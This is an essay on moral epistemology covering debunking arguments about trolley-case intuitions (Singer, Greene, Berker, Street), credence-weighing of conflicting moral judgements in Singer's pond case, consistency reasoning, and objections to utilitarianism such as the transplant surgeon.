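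Schmittat and Burgmer (2020), in *Lay Beliefs in Moral Expertise*, found that laypeople associate moral experts with a virtuous character and concern for others, and consider formal training less important for moral experts than for other experts. Participants suggested professional judges as an example, but the judges Schmittat and Burgmer asked did not claim these qualities for themselves.

People can admire someone who is not virtuous. One of Zagzebski's own examples of an admirable person was Jean Vanier, who founded the L'Arche communities for people with intellectual disabilities. In 2020, after his death, an inquiry commissioned by L'Arche found that he had sexually abused several women. Zagzebski can rightly reply that people would not have admired him if they had known, but that is because they already judged such abuse to be wrong. If we need moral judgements to decide who is virtuous,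 we cannot use the judgements of the virtuous as our only data.

They might still be valuable on questions where other people's judgements are suspect. John Woolman, an eighteenth-century American Quaker, came to believe slavery was wrong when many respectable Quakers owned slaves. It would be circular to trust him on slavery because he was good and call him good because he was right about slavery. But we can recognise some of what made him a better judge than his neighbours without first agreeing with him. He travelled to see how enslaved people lived, and he gave up business and comforts that depended on their labour, so he had less to gain from thinking slavery was permissible.

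## Whether the origin of a judgement can discredit it

Slaveholders profited from slavery, so they would probably have believed it was permissible whether or not it was. That is a reason to distrust their belief. Philosophers call this a debunking argument, meaning an argument that a judgement deserves less trust because of what caused it. A selective debunking argument discredits only some moral judgements, while a global one threatens them all, including those of whoever makes the argument.

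Peter Singer has used a selective argument against the verdict that it is wrong to push the man off the footbridge. If he is right, that verdict is no objection to utilitarianism, no matter how many people share it or how firmly they hold it. Much of his evidence comes from the psychologist and philosopher Joshua Greene.

### Greene's experiments

In *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment*, Greene and colleagues (2001) tried to explain why most people would turn the trolley but not push the man. They suspected that the thought of pushing someone to his death provokes a stronger emotional reaction. In each of two experiments, nine people lay in a brain scanner and judged whether the acts proposed in 60 dilemmas were "appropriate" or "inappropriate". Some of the dilemmas had nothing to do with morality, and coders had divided the rest into "personal" and "impersonal".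 A dilemma was personal if the act was likely to cause serious bodily harm to particular people, other than by redirecting an existing threat. The personal dilemmas included pushing the man and throwing people off a sinking lifeboat, while the impersonal ones included turning the trolley and keeping the money from a lost wallet.

Personal dilemmas produced more activity in brain areas that earlier research had linked to emotion, and less in some areas linked to working memory. In the second experiment, people took longer to approve of a personal harm than to reject it, averaging 6.8 seconds compared with 5.0. Greene and colleagues inferred that those who approved had to overcome an emotional reaction first.

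The difference in speed turned out to be misleading. Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, explains that one of the personal dilemmas asked whether to push a hated boss off a building to be rid of him. Almost everyone quickly said no to cases like this, which brought down the average time for that answer. When Greene's team left such cases out, they found no reliable difference in speed.

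In 2008 Greene and his colleagues tried a better test, which Quinlan and Cohen (2025) describe in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*. Participants judged dilemmas while also watching for the number 5 in a stream of digits. The extra task slowed utilitarian answers but not the others, as we would expect if only utilitarian answers take effort. But it did not make utilitarian answers less common, which Berker counts against Greene's theory.

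That theory, the two-process account of moral judgement, holds that fast emotional reactions produce the verdicts typical of duty-based ethics, that slower reasoning produces utilitarian verdicts, and that the two processes compete when someone considers a case like the footbridge.

### Singer's argument and Greene's version

Singer (2005), in *Ethics and Intuitions*, combined the 2001 findings with a hypothesis about evolution. His argument has these steps:

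1. For most of our evolutionary history, human beings lived in small groups and could attack one another only at close range, for example by hitting, pushing or strangling.
2. They therefore evolved immediate emotional reactions to violence of that kind. The thought of pushing the man triggers such a reaction, and the thought of throwing a switch does not.
3. This explains why people judge the two cases differently.
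4. It makes no moral difference whether a way of killing was possible a million years ago or became possible only recently.
5. So there is very probably no morally relevant difference between the cases.
6. One death is a lesser tragedy than five.
7. So the bystander should push the man, just as he should turn the trolley.

Singer does not think evolution shows what is right, and he criticises writers who read moral lessons into it. Steps 4 and 6 are moral claims. He suggests that step 6, unlike the reaction to pushing, does not come from our evolutionary past. He also cites the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who told people about a brother and sister who sleep together once, use two forms of contraception and come to no harm. Most people said this was wrong, and many still thought so after giving up every reason they had offered.

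Step 5 is too strong. In *Fresh Air?*, Tersman (2007) distinguishes explaining why people hold a belief from explaining why it is true. Schooling explains why people believe that the earth is round, and physics explains why it is round. Similarly, evolution might explain why people condemn the push even if something else about the push makes it wrong. The first four steps support only the weaker conclusion that people's different reactions are no evidence of a moral difference.

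Greene's version depends less on prehistory. Greene (2010), in *Notes on “The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience” by Selim Berker*, a work in progress, describes a 2009 study that asked separate groups about four ways of getting the man off the bridge:

| How the agent makes the man fall | Share who found it acceptable |
|---|---|
| Pushing him by hand | 31% |
| Pushing him with a pole | 33% |
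| Opening a trap door with a switch next to him | 59% |
| Opening the trap door with a switch further away | 63% |

People's verdicts depended on whether the agent used muscular force on the man, while touch and distance made little difference. Greene adds the premise that such force is morally irrelevant, and concludes that the verdicts are at least somewhat unreliable. He blames the emotional verdicts, because someone who only counted lives would answer all four questions the same way.

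### Where the two-process account stands

Some later evidence supports the account. Greene cites three laboratories that found more utilitarian answers among patients with damage to brain areas involved in emotion. The 2014 paper *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* lists studies in which people with more working memory, or a greater tendency to question their first thoughts, also gave more utilitarian answers.

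Attempts to interfere with reasoning have had mixed results. *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* (2025) cites experiments in which memorising digits or patterns of dots reduced utilitarian choices, but says the effect is still disputed. *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (2016) reports no significant effect from a mental task (311 participants) or from time pressure (1,102 participants).

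People can also reach utilitarian answers because they feel less empathic concern, without reasoning more carefully, as *Low Levels of Empathic Concern Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment* (2013) points out. This is a problem for anyone who takes such answers as a sign of careful thought.

Christensen and Gomila (2026), in *Rethinking Moral Judgment*, raise a more direct problem. They had tested a new set of dilemmas that controlled for whether the harm was intended, whether it was avoidable and whether the agent benefited, and did not find the pattern Greene reported in 2001. People answered quickly when they were sure an act was acceptable or sure it was not, and slowly when they were torn. Christensen and Gomila conclude that a slow answer indicates conflict and need not involve reasoning about consequences. They also cite a 2012 experiment in which making people angry led to more utilitarian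 answers, while disgusting them led to fewer.

Quinlan and Cohen object to the way researchers classify the answers. Most studies count any decision to save the larger group as the result of utilitarian reasoning, but someone might reach that decision at random, or by asking what a brave person would do. Researchers who assume the link between answers and reasoning cannot test it in the same experiment. Quinlan and Cohen call the evidence for the account "tenuous, equivocal, or both". That may be harsh on the studies of brain-damaged patients, but they are right that the 2001 scans compared kinds of dilemma, not people who gave different answers.

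Emotion probably influences some of these verdicts, and reflection probably changes some of them. But the research does not justify treating duty-based judgements in general as emotional and utilitarian ones as reasoned. This weakens Singer's claim that people who would push the man have let reason overrule emotion.

### Berker's reply

Berker argues that brain scans would not favour utilitarianism even if the two-process account were true. Showing that emotion produces duty-based judgements would not be enough to discredit them, because many philosophers think emotions help people see what matters. We also cannot dismiss emotional reactions as quick but unreliable shortcuts. Psychologists can identify bad shortcuts in reasoning about probability because they know the right answers, but utilitarians and their opponents disagree about the right answers in ethics. Appealing to evolution does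 not help either, since evolution presumably also shaped the abilities behind utilitarian judgements, mathematics and science.

He thinks the best version of the argument is that duty-based judgements respond to how "personal" a harm is, and that this is morally irrelevant. But he doubts that they respond to this. Duty-based ethics also condemns lies and broken promises, which may involve no bodily harm. And in one of Kamm's cases, five people are sitting on a giant turntable in the path of a trolley, and pushing the turntable swings them to safety but crushes a bystander. This is a personal harm by the 2001 definition, yet Kamm finds it permissible. If someone did identify what duty-based judgements respond to, it might not seem irrelevant. Defenders of those judgements could also reply that utilitarian judgements ignore something relevant, such as the fact that the person who dies is not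 the person who benefits.

Berker's main objection is that the argument relies on a moral intuition that no brain scan could establish, namely that a feature such as personal force does not matter morally. Once we accept that intuition, we no longer need the scans, because a judgement that depends on an irrelevant feature is suspect whether it comes from emotion or reasoning, and whatever its evolutionary history.

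He allows that neuroscience can provide hints. Suppose a brain area that is active when people make a certain logical mistake is also active when they judge that killing infants is wrong. This would not be a reason to doubt the judgement. It might prompt someone to look for the same mistake in their moral thinking, but if they found it, the mistake would be the reason for doubt.

### Greene's answer

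Greene agrees that his argument needs a moral premise, but denies that this makes the science irrelevant. For example, research suggests that a defendant's race influences juries in capital cases. To conclude that some of their decisions are unfair, we need the further premise that race should not influence them, which no experiment could prove. But it would be absurd to say that the research contributes nothing to that conclusion.

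This is a good reply on behalf of experiments in general. Nobody could have known by reflection alone that opening a trap door would win nearly twice as much approval as pushing with a pole. Both sides can also accept the moral premise, since Berker agrees that it makes no difference whether someone kills with bare hands or from a distance. But the evidence came from a questionnaire, so Berker is still right about the scans. Greene more or less concedes this, saying that neuroscience supports the two-process account but that the account does not depend on it.

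He also has an argument that does not depend on which features matter. He compares the mind to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. The automatic settings work well for ordinary photographs because the manufacturer designed them for those. Similarly, our emotional reactions have been adjusted to familiar problems by trial and error, through evolution, culture and personal experience. He argues that it would be a "cognitive miracle" if they also worked well for new problems, such as global warming, so we should rely on conscious reasoning for those.

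Trolley cases are strange, which is a reason for caution about them. But the argument does not favour utilitarianism, as the lecture notes *Greene contra Ethics* point out in discussing a later version of it. It applies to intuitions about principles as well as cases, and few tasks are less familiar than weighing everyone's good from the point of view of the universe. Greene would assign that task to conscious reasoning, but reasoning needs premises, and thinking slowly about an unfamiliar premise does not make it safer. The argument hardly affects Ross's main example, keeping promises, which is about as familiar as moral problems get.

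### Distortion and missing evidence

Tersman answers Singer's complaint that reflective equilibrium becomes nearly empty if it can accommodate findings like Greene's. If certain emotional reactions turn out to distort judgement, Tersman argues, we can add them to the influences that Rawls's filter excludes. The method would still have content, because it would still imply that no moral belief is justified independently of how it fits with other beliefs.

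This shows that Greene's results do not refute reflective equilibrium, but it doesn't settle whether the emotional reactions are a distortion. Tersman doubts that they are, since someone may need empathy to notice whose interests are at stake.

He thinks the origins of a judgement pose a different and more serious problem. After the murder of the Swedish prime minister Olof Palme, his widow picked a suspect out of a line-up. But she had already heard that the man the police suspected was an alcoholic, and he was the only person in the line-up who looked like one. The appeal court acquitted the suspect. What she had heard could explain her choice whether or not he was the killer, so her choice was no longer good evidence, even though it had not been shown to be wrong. If evolution can explain a moral judgement without assuming that it is true, the judgement seems to lose its value as evidence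 in the same way.

This reasoning is hard to limit to only some moral judgements. Tersman sees no good account of how an act's being wrong could cause anyone to believe that it is wrong. We have such an account for colour, since a red surface reflects light that affects our eyes and brains. If moral judgements need a similar account before they can count as evidence, perhaps none of them count.

### Street's dilemma

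Sharon Street developed a global argument in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). It is aimed at realists, who hold that some things are right or valuable independently of anyone's attitudes. Street starts from the claim that natural selection has strongly influenced what people value. For example, people who cared for their children left more descendants. Realists must then say whether natural selection tended to lead people towards the independent truths:

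- If it did not, it would be a remarkable coincidence if our values were close to the truth, and many of them are probably mistaken.
- If it did, realists have to explain why recognising those truths helped our ancestors to reproduce. Street thinks there is a better explanation. Caring for children helps them survive, whether or not it is independently true that parents ought to do it.

Street concludes that we should reject realism and accept that value depends on our attitudes. Her argument therefore doesn't discredit the moral judgements of people who already think this. Berker contrasts her with Richard Joyce, who uses similar premises to conclude that no moral judgement is justified. Berker finds neither argument convincing.

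Kagan takes the second option. The lecture slides *Which Moral Scenarios Are Unfamiliar?* quote his claim that a faculty which gets some basic moral truths right must have given our ancestors an advantage. But realists need to say what the advantage was. It is easy to see why failing to notice a predator was dangerous, but much harder to see how failing to notice a moral truth was dangerous, apart from the effects of acting badly.

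### Whether impartial benevolence escapes

Singer needs at least one moral principle that an evolutionary explanation does not discredit, and he proposes Sidgwick's axiom that one person's good is no more important than another's. Evolution can explain why people favour their relatives and those who help them in return. Monkeys, for example, groom one another and may attack a partner who fails to reciprocate. But concern for strangers merely because they are human would have brought no evolutionary advantage. If natural selection did not produce the belief in impartiality, Singer can say that reason did.

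Tersman offers other explanations for the belief in impartiality. One is that Christianity taught people to extend their love beyond family and tribe, and spread through the Roman Empire partly because that message suited a population of many peoples and faiths. Singer dismisses common intuitions about suicide and euthanasia as a legacy of Christianity, so he can hardly ignore its influence on a principle he accepts. Tersman also suggests that people might reach impartiality by first thinking that their own pain is bad, then finding no relevant difference between it and anyone else's.

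Singer could welcome this last explanation, since good reasoning involves looking for relevant differences. He could add that mathematicians know truths that were of no use to our ancestors. This is his best defence, but the reasoning starts from the judgement that one's own pain is bad, which is easy to explain by natural selection. The axiom also leaves open what is good for people, so to get from it to utilitarianism, Singer needs a claim about well-being, which will probably depend on evolved likes and dislikes. Street's dilemma therefore still applies to utilitarianism as a whole, even if impartiality escapes it.

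Ross, who compared moral knowledge to mathematics, could defend the duty to keep promises in the same way. Singer can fairly reply that promise-keeping is a form of reciprocity, which evolution explains well. This makes Ross's principle somewhat more suspect than impartiality, but only if we ignore cultural explanations like Tersman's.

### What an argument from origins must show

Every judgement has causes, so finding one is not enough to discredit the judgement. A critic first needs evidence that the suggested cause affects the judgement. There is such evidence for the effect of muscular force on the footbridge verdict. Singer's account of how the reaction evolved is plausible but much less certain.

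The critic must then show that the cause makes the judgement a poor guide to the truth. Greed makes the slaveholder's judgement a poor guide because slavery was profitable whether or not it was permissible. The critic can also show that a judgement responds to an irrelevant feature, but this requires a moral premise, which should be more secure than the judgement under attack. "Pushing does not matter in itself" is a good premise because people who condemn the push can accept it, whereas "Only the number of deaths matters" would assume that they are wrong.

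Discrediting the origin of a judgement can leave other support for it intact. Greene recognises this in discussing incest between consenting adults who cannot have children together. He suggests that people's aversion to incest evolved because it prevented genetic disease, which is not a danger in such a case. But he concludes only that if the relationship is harmless and nobody can justify condemning it in some other way, we have no reason to think it wrong.

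A selective argument must also leave intact the judgements its author relies on. Singer's appeal to Christian influence fails this test, but Greene's finding about muscular force passes it, because a judgement based on counting lives is the same whether the agent uses a pole or a switch. The finding is a good reason to discount the extra disapproval of pushing, but it does not explain why 37% of people still objected when the agent opened a trap door from a distance. A critic of utilitarianism can therefore use the trap door case instead of the pushing case, though fewer people will share the judgement.

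## How to weigh judgements that cannot all be true

Learning where a judgement came from can make it less credible without showing that it is false. So when judgements conflict, we need some way to compare how credible they are.

The example of the two children contained four claims that cannot all be true: (A) it is wrong to let the child in the pond drown to save $5, (B) it is permissible not to give the $5 that would save a distant child, (C) distance does not matter in itself, and (D) no other difference between the cases matters. Suppose, for illustration, that someone considers each claim separately and gives A a credence (a degree of confidence from 0 to 1) of 0.95, B 0.7, C 0.9 and D 0.8.

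If the four claims are independent, meaning that the truth of one does not affect how likely the others are, the probability that all four are true is 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.479. But they cannot all be true, so the person has to scale up the total probability of the remaining possibilities, 0.521, to 1. The new credence in each claim is (old credence − 0.479) / 0.521. For B, that is 0.221 / 0.521, or 0.42.

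The last two columns repeat the calculation for someone who first lowers B to 0.5 after learning something that discredits its origin.

| Claim | Initial credence | Revised credence | Initial credence, B discredited | Revised credence, B discredited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| D | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

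Every claim loses some credence, but B, the least secure, loses the most. The formula multiplies the doubt about each claim (1 minus its credence) by the same factor, here about 1.9, so larger doubts grow by more. The doubt about A rises from 0.05 to 0.10, and the doubt about B from 0.30 to 0.58.

When B is discredited, credence in it falls in two stages, which match Huemer's distinction between two kinds of defeater. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think an intuition unreliable, while a rebutting defeater is a reason to think its content false. Learning that B has a disreputable origin might leave someone with no view about it, which a credence of 0.5 roughly represents. The other three claims, which together imply that B is false, then lower that credence to 0.24. Those three also lose less credence than before, because B is now more likely to be the false one.

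Huemer describes a sceptic who would withhold judgement about the whole puzzle because no solution is obviously the most plausible. The figures support a more limited response, because someone can be quite unsure which claim is false and still be 90% sure that it is wrong to let the child in the pond drown.

### What the calculation assumes

At least one of the four claims must be false, so the four doubts must add up to at least 1, whether or not the claims are independent. They initially add up to 0.65, so the person was too confident overall and has to add at least 0.35 of doubt. Logic does not determine how to divide that doubt among the claims. The formula divides it in a particular way because it treats the claims as independent.

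The claims may not be independent. Suppose C and D both rest on the same impartial outlook, so that C is true whenever D is. The initial probability that all four claims are true is then 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.532, and B falls to 0.36 instead of 0.42. Other connections between the claims would change the figures differently. The formula also omits a second impossible combination, in which C and D are true but A and B are both false. Excluding it changes each revised credence by at most 0.02.

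People who count judgements as separate pieces of evidence will overestimate the support for a claim if those judgements share a cause. Suppose someone thinks claim B is as likely to be true as false, and three friends who are right about such questions 70% of the time all say it is true. If the friends reached their views independently, each report multiplies the odds in favour of B by 7/3, so the odds become 343 to 27, a probability of about 0.93. If two of the friends are only repeating the third, the probability is 0.70.

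The same problem limits Huemer's comparison of correct intuitions to witnesses who report the same number plate. Errors can also agree because they share a cause, as a slaveholder's self-serving judgements might.

### What should set the starting weights

With the other figures unchanged, B ends up below 0.5 only if it starts below about 0.76. If B starts above D, D becomes the claim to suspect. People who start with different weights can therefore agree about the logic and the method and still disagree about charity.

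We can hardly ignore how sure someone feels of each judgement, since someone who had no confidence in any of the four claims would have no conflict to resolve. But weighing judgements by confidence assumes that people tend to be surer of true moral claims than of false ones, and Brandt said nobody had given us reason to believe this. Confidence also depends on how vividly we picture a case. A child in a pond is easier to picture than one we will never meet, which could make people surer of A than of B even if A were no better supported. So Huemer advises against judging an intuition solely by its strength.

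Stability is easier to test. If a person's verdict on a case changes although nothing relevant has changed, at least one of the verdicts was wrong. But it can be hard to tell whether anything relevant has changed. Someone who gives up B after comparing the two children may have learned something, and that should not count against their new view. A judgement can also be stable because it is a deeply rooted prejudice.

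Agreement deserves weight only to the extent that people reached their views independently. Most people in rich countries accept B, but they also grew up thinking of charity as generous and optional. Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, points out that this idea has not always seemed obvious, and quotes Thomas Aquinas, who held that people owe the poor, by natural right, whatever they have in superabundance. Aquinas had cultural influences of his own, but his view suggests that the agreement about B is partly local. Huemer would set aside intuitions that are not widely shared or are specific to one's own culture. This rule is sensible if mistakes tend to be more local than truths, but applied strictly, it would have led John Woolman to distrust his early opposition to slavery.

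Self-interest is a reason to doubt B, because accepting B saves people money. Huemer notes that the bias can also run the other way, since poor people benefit when others accept a duty to help. But people can be right about a claim that benefits them, as enslaved people were in believing that slavery was wrong. It may be more useful to ask whether a claim convinces the people who would lose by it. A does well on this test, since nearly everyone who accepts it could one day have to pay for the shoes.

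A judgement also deserves less weight if we can explain why people would hold it even if it were false. Singer offers such an explanation for B. A society has to stop its members from killing and robbing one another, but it can survive without helping outsiders. So we would expect people to condemn theft and treat distant aid as optional, whether or not aid is a duty.

Explanations of this kind are too easy to find. Huemer discusses Singer's qualified defence of infanticide, which discounts our horror at killing babies partly because evolution would have made us protective of them and because small, helpless creatures move us. A child drowning in a pond is also small and helpless, so similar reasoning seems to count against A. The best answer is to use a case with a different victim. In one from Unger's *Living High and Letting Die* (1996), a grown man has injured himself while trespassing,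 and people still think it very wrong to abandon him.

These reasons for giving a judgement more or less weight overlap, so the problem of independence arises again. Someone who gives B less weight for being self-interested, and then less again because self-interest would explain the mistake, has counted the same defect twice.

### Ways out of the pond conflict

Singer gives up B. He argues that we ought to prevent something very bad if we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. This principle explains A, because a child's death is very bad and muddy clothes are not morally significant. It also makes no exception for distance.

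Singer also answers the suggestion that a potential donor has less of a duty because millions of others could give. He says it would be absurd to think that pulling the child out of the pond is less important because other people are standing around doing nothing. A more careful version is that if everyone in similar circumstances gave £5, there would be enough for the refugees from Bengal, so nobody has to give more than £5. Singer replies that this would follow only if everyone actually gave £5, which they won't.

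Unger agrees with the conclusion but thinks Singer's argument leads to a stand-off. Anyone who is sure that it is permissible to ignore a charity's appeal can treat that judgement as a reason to reject Singer's principle. Unger tries to break the deadlock with a pair of cases:

- **The Envelope.** You throw away a letter from UNICEF asking for $100. As a result, over thirty more children die than if you had sent the money.
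- **The Vintage Sedan.** A man with a badly cut leg will lose it unless you drive him to hospital. His blood would do over $5,000 of damage to the seats of your restored Mercedes, so you drive away, and he loses the leg.

Most people think that driving away from the injured man is seriously wrong and that throwing away the letter is not wrong at all. Yet helping the man would cost over fifty times as much as answering the letter, and would save his leg rather than more than thirty lives. The man is also largely responsible for his injury, while the children are not responsible for their situation.

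Unger considers nine differences that might justify the usual verdicts, such as urgency and the number of other possible rescuers, first separately and then in combination. He concludes that we condemn driving away mainly because the man's need is so conspicuous, and that conspicuousness has little moral weight. He is both looking for counterexamples to claim D and explaining the mistake in claim B. If the failure to find a relevant difference raised someone's initial credence in D from 0.8 to 0.9, and their initial credence in B stayed at 0.7, their revised credence in B would be 0.35 instead of 0.42.

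We could just as consistently conclude that it was permissible to abandon the man, and also the child in the pond. Unger finds this view repellent, and almost nobody defends it.

The main reason to resist both arguments is how much they would require of us. Singer accepts that, as the world is, people ought to be working full time to relieve great suffering. On the resulting view, failing to give away nearly everything is comparable to murder. The sceptic Huemer describes adds that this view is not obviously much more plausible than denying A, or than holding that it matters how conspicuous someone's suffering is. But B concerns a single gift of $5. Its falsity implies a duty to give nearly everything only if we also assume that what people have already given makes no difference to whether they must give again. Someone could reject both B and that assumption, but they would still have to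 explain why, as most of us think, a person who saves one child from a pond in the morning must save another in the afternoon.

Other philosophers keep B and look for a relevant difference. Frances Kamm rejects C. According to the University of Southampton's summary of her argument, what is close "looms larger" from a person's own perspective, and morality allows us to act from that perspective. If we do, we acquire strong duties to people near us. This may explain why we are allowed to attend to the child in front of us first, but it's less clear why we would have a duty to spend $5 on that child and no duty to spend it on the other. In some experiments, the apparent effect of distance on people's verdicts turned out to come from other features, such as how directly the helper learned of the need.

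Someone can also reject D without saying what the other difference is, just as a mathematician can reasonably suspect that a proof contains a mistake before finding it. But the suspicion becomes harder to defend after a long, unsuccessful search, and a proposed difference should seem relevant for some reason besides rescuing B.

### Consistency reasoning

Singer and Unger both ask us to treat two cases alike unless we can find a morally relevant difference. Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar have studied this kind of thinking, which they call moral consistency reasoning, since 2012. Paulo (2019) recounts their main example in *Moral Consistency Reasoning Reconsidered*. During the Second World War, Jan Baalsrud, a Norwegian resistance fighter on the run from the Nazis, collapsed at the door of a Norwegian family. The mother feared that the Nazis would kill her family for hiding him, and reluctantly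 decided to surrender him. Her son Marius asked what she would want a family in Oslo to do if he himself were at their door. She could see no relevant difference between the cases, and the family decided to do all they could to save Jan.

Her two judgements were about different people, so they did not strictly contradict each other. Campbell and Kumar call them practically inconsistent, because they would have led to incompatible actions if the cases had been the same. Paulo describes the process for the pond case. We react quickly to each case, notice that the cases are similar but our reactions are not, and look for a difference between the cases. If distance comes to mind but does not seem to matter, the inconsistency becomes uncomfortable. We then either revise the less tenable reaction or suggest another difference and start again. Unlike the search for reflective equilibrium, this does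 not require anyone to formulate a general principle.

It also doesn't guarantee that they will revise the right judgement. The mother could have answered that a family in Oslo should surrender Marius too. *If You're Going to Do Wrong, At Least Do It Right* (Barak-Corren, Tsay and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar pattern with trolleys. People who saw the switch and footbridge cases together tended to reject action in both, although most people approve of turning the trolley when they see that case alone. But when participants had to choose between two harmful acts, they preferred the one that saved more lives, even though they found it more repugnant.

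Kumar and May argue in *Moral Reasoning and Moral Progress* that consistency reasoning changes people's minds. They interpret the order effect in trolley studies as an example. They also think such reasoning contributed to the acceptance of gay people, as many straight people discovered that a friend or relative they admired was gay and saw no reason to think worse of gay strangers.

Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, are unconvinced by Campbell and Kumar's evidence that consistency reasoning changes people's opinions. They could find only three papers cited for this claim, all about order effects in trolley cases, and none tested consistency reasoning directly. The effects could have other explanations, and in one study the order moved the average rating of the switch case by only half a point on a seven-point scale. Rehren and Blunden allow that small changes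 could add up if people reasoned this way often and the changes lasted, but they know of no research that shows either. They also note that the historical evidence is ambiguous. Knowing gay people may make someone more tolerant, but tolerant people may also be more willing to get to know them.

These are strong objections to the claim that consistency reasoning drives large moral changes. There is better evidence that moral arguments in general have small effects. Kumar and May describe a 2015 study in which people who read a version of the organ case became less confident that we should do whatever saves the most lives. In other experiments, people who read a philosophical argument for helping the global poor pledged slightly more of a possible bonus to charity than people who did not. Students who studied an argument against eating factory-farmed meat bought slightly more meatless meals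 over the following weeks, and a later study replicated the result. That is some evidence of a lasting effect, although the argument relied on a principle about causing pain, not on a comparison of two cases.

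## What justifies rejecting an ethical theory

Philosophers most often reject an ethical theory because one of its verdicts conflicts with a moral judgement. They also reject theories that are inconsistent, explain things badly, give too little guidance, require too much of people, or have bad effects when people follow or publicise them. Some of these faults show that a theory is false, while others may only show that it would be unwelcome if it were true.

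### Contradiction

Suppose a theory forbids all lies and also requires people to save innocent lives whenever they can. If lying to a murderer is the only way to save his innocent victim, the theory implies that the lie is both wrong and required. If no act can be both, the theory contradicts itself and can't be true.

Defenders can usually repair a theory whose two rules contradict each other. They can rank the rules, or treat them as prima facie duties, as Ross did. A contradiction therefore tends to refute one version of a theory but not the idea behind it.

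Rule consequentialists hold that an act is right if it follows the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results. Critics ask why anyone who cares only about results would keep a rule when breaking it would do more good. In *Self-Defeat, Publicity, and Incoherence*, Ben Eggleston argues that theories which pursue the good only indirectly are incoherent and therefore unacceptable. Brad Hooker, a rule consequentialist, has a good reply. He accepts the theory because it fits his considered judgements, not because he starts from the aim of producing the most good.

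### The surgeon and the five patients

The best-known verdict that seems plainly false is that a surgeon may kill one healthy person to save five patients. In Thomson's version, the five patients are dying and each needs an organ. The surgeon asks a healthy young man with the right blood type for his organs, and he refuses. Everybody Thomson asked said that it would be wrong to operate without his consent. Kamm (2024) explains that opponents of utilitarianism use the case against the claim that it is *always* right to bring about the greater good.

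Utilitarians can deny that their theory recommends the killing in realistic conditions. Suppose that if the story got out, 100 people would eventually die because they were afraid to see a doctor. The operation saves five people and kills one, a net gain of four lives, so if the chance of discovery is above 4%, it can be expected to do more harm than good. *Counterintuitive intuitions*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, points out that one of the dying patients could supply organs for the other four. In Thomson's version, the patient who needs a heart may have two good lungs and two good kidneys, which are the organs the others need. Five people would then survive, as many as if the surgeon killed the young man.

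These are good reasons for real surgeons not to kill anyone, but a critic can stipulate that nobody will find out and that the patients' organs are unsuitable. According to the blog post, intuition is a poor guide to a case with so many odd assumptions. That is a reason for caution, but fear of a scandal is probably not why most people condemn the surgeon, so stipulating secrecy is unlikely to change their minds.

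Another reply is that the intuition is a useful habit, which is how Hare explained our repugnance at hanging an innocent man. In *On the Equivalence of Trolleys and Transplants*, Howard Nye asks whether attacking someone directly differs in itself from harming them as a side effect, or whether the two differ only in how likely they usually are to cause harm and bring benefits. If only the probabilities differ, a strong aversion to direct attacks would serve us well in ordinary life but mislead us about the surgeon.

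Like Hare's, this explanation protects utilitarianism without supporting it. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and thinks people would be 95% likely to recoil from the surgeon's act if the theory were false. If they think the reaction would be only 30% likely if the theory were true, learning of it should lower their credence to (0.6 × 0.3) / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.95), or 0.32. If they raise the 30% to 90% because the habit is useful, their credence falls only to 0.59. But this calculation treats the reaction as a psychological fact. A critic who argues directly from the claim that the surgeon acts wrongly may be unmoved by an account of why people believe it.

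Utilitarians can also accept the verdict. *What a way to go*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that saving the five is plain common sense once the idealised case is clear. *Objections to Utilitarianism*, a chapter of an online textbook, argues for such verdicts with a thought experiment. If all six people were put into suitcases and shuffled so that nobody knew who was the healthy one, each would want the surgeon to operate, because the operation would raise their chance of surviving from one in six to five in six.

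This argument is serious because people who are not utilitarians can feel its force. But the young man, unlike someone in a suitcase, knows who he is, and he has refused. Utilitarians and their critics disagree about whether what he would have agreed to matters more than what he actually said.

### When accepting a verdict is reasonable

Impossibility results in population ethics suggest that no theory can keep every plausible judgement. If so, every theorist has to accept something unwelcome. *Objections to Utilitarianism* adds that strong arguments for a theory, and worse problems for its rivals, can outweigh a bad verdict.

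One can reasonably accept the verdict about the surgeon if one has arguments for it, such as the one about the suitcases, and can explain, without assuming utilitarianism, why it seems false. It is not reasonable to accept the verdict only because utilitarianism implies it. Someone who thinks that whatever the law permits is right could defend that theory against the example of slavery in the same way.

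If no verdict would make a defender give up the theory, judgements about cases are not a test of it, and all its support must come from somewhere else. Hare took roughly this position, and it is consistent. But someone who takes it cannot also count welcome verdicts in the theory's favour. A utilitarian who dismisses the surgeon case on these grounds should not cite utilitarianism's condemnation of slavery as evidence that the theory is true.

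### The right verdict for the wrong reason

*Practical Equilibrium* (Eggleston, 2010) mentions that Kant encouraged people to treat animals well so as not to stifle their own humane feelings. Most people, however, think kicking a dog is wrong mainly because it hurts the dog. We can test Kant's explanation by imagining that the kicker is about to die, so the effect on his character no longer matters. If the kick still seems wrong, Kant's reason is at best part of the explanation. The utilitarian who forbids the surgeon to operate because it might cause a scandal has a similar problem, since the main objection seems to be what the surgeon would do to the young man.

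A defender can reply that people may be mistaken about reasons as well as verdicts. This reply is stronger here than against the charge of a false verdict, because we are usually less sure why an act is wrong than that it is wrong. For decades, philosophers have largely agreed that the surgeon may not operate while disagreeing about why. But the defender still has to explain why the verdict stays the same when the supposed reason for it disappears.

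### Silence and vagueness

Many deontologists who forbid a surgeon to kill one person to save five would allow the killing if it saved a million. They rarely say how many lives are enough to justify it. *Objections to Utilitarianism* presents this as a dilemma. It seems extreme to forbid the killing however many lives are at stake, but any particular threshold seems arbitrary.

The deontologist can answer that there may be no exact threshold, just as no exact number of hairs separates bald people from everyone else. Precision also doesn't guarantee truth. The rule "Do whatever the oldest person present recommends" is precise but absurd. Utilitarianism is exact in principle, but people often cannot predict consequences well enough to apply it. Utilitarians who think well-being consists of several goods may also have trouble weighing those goods against each other.

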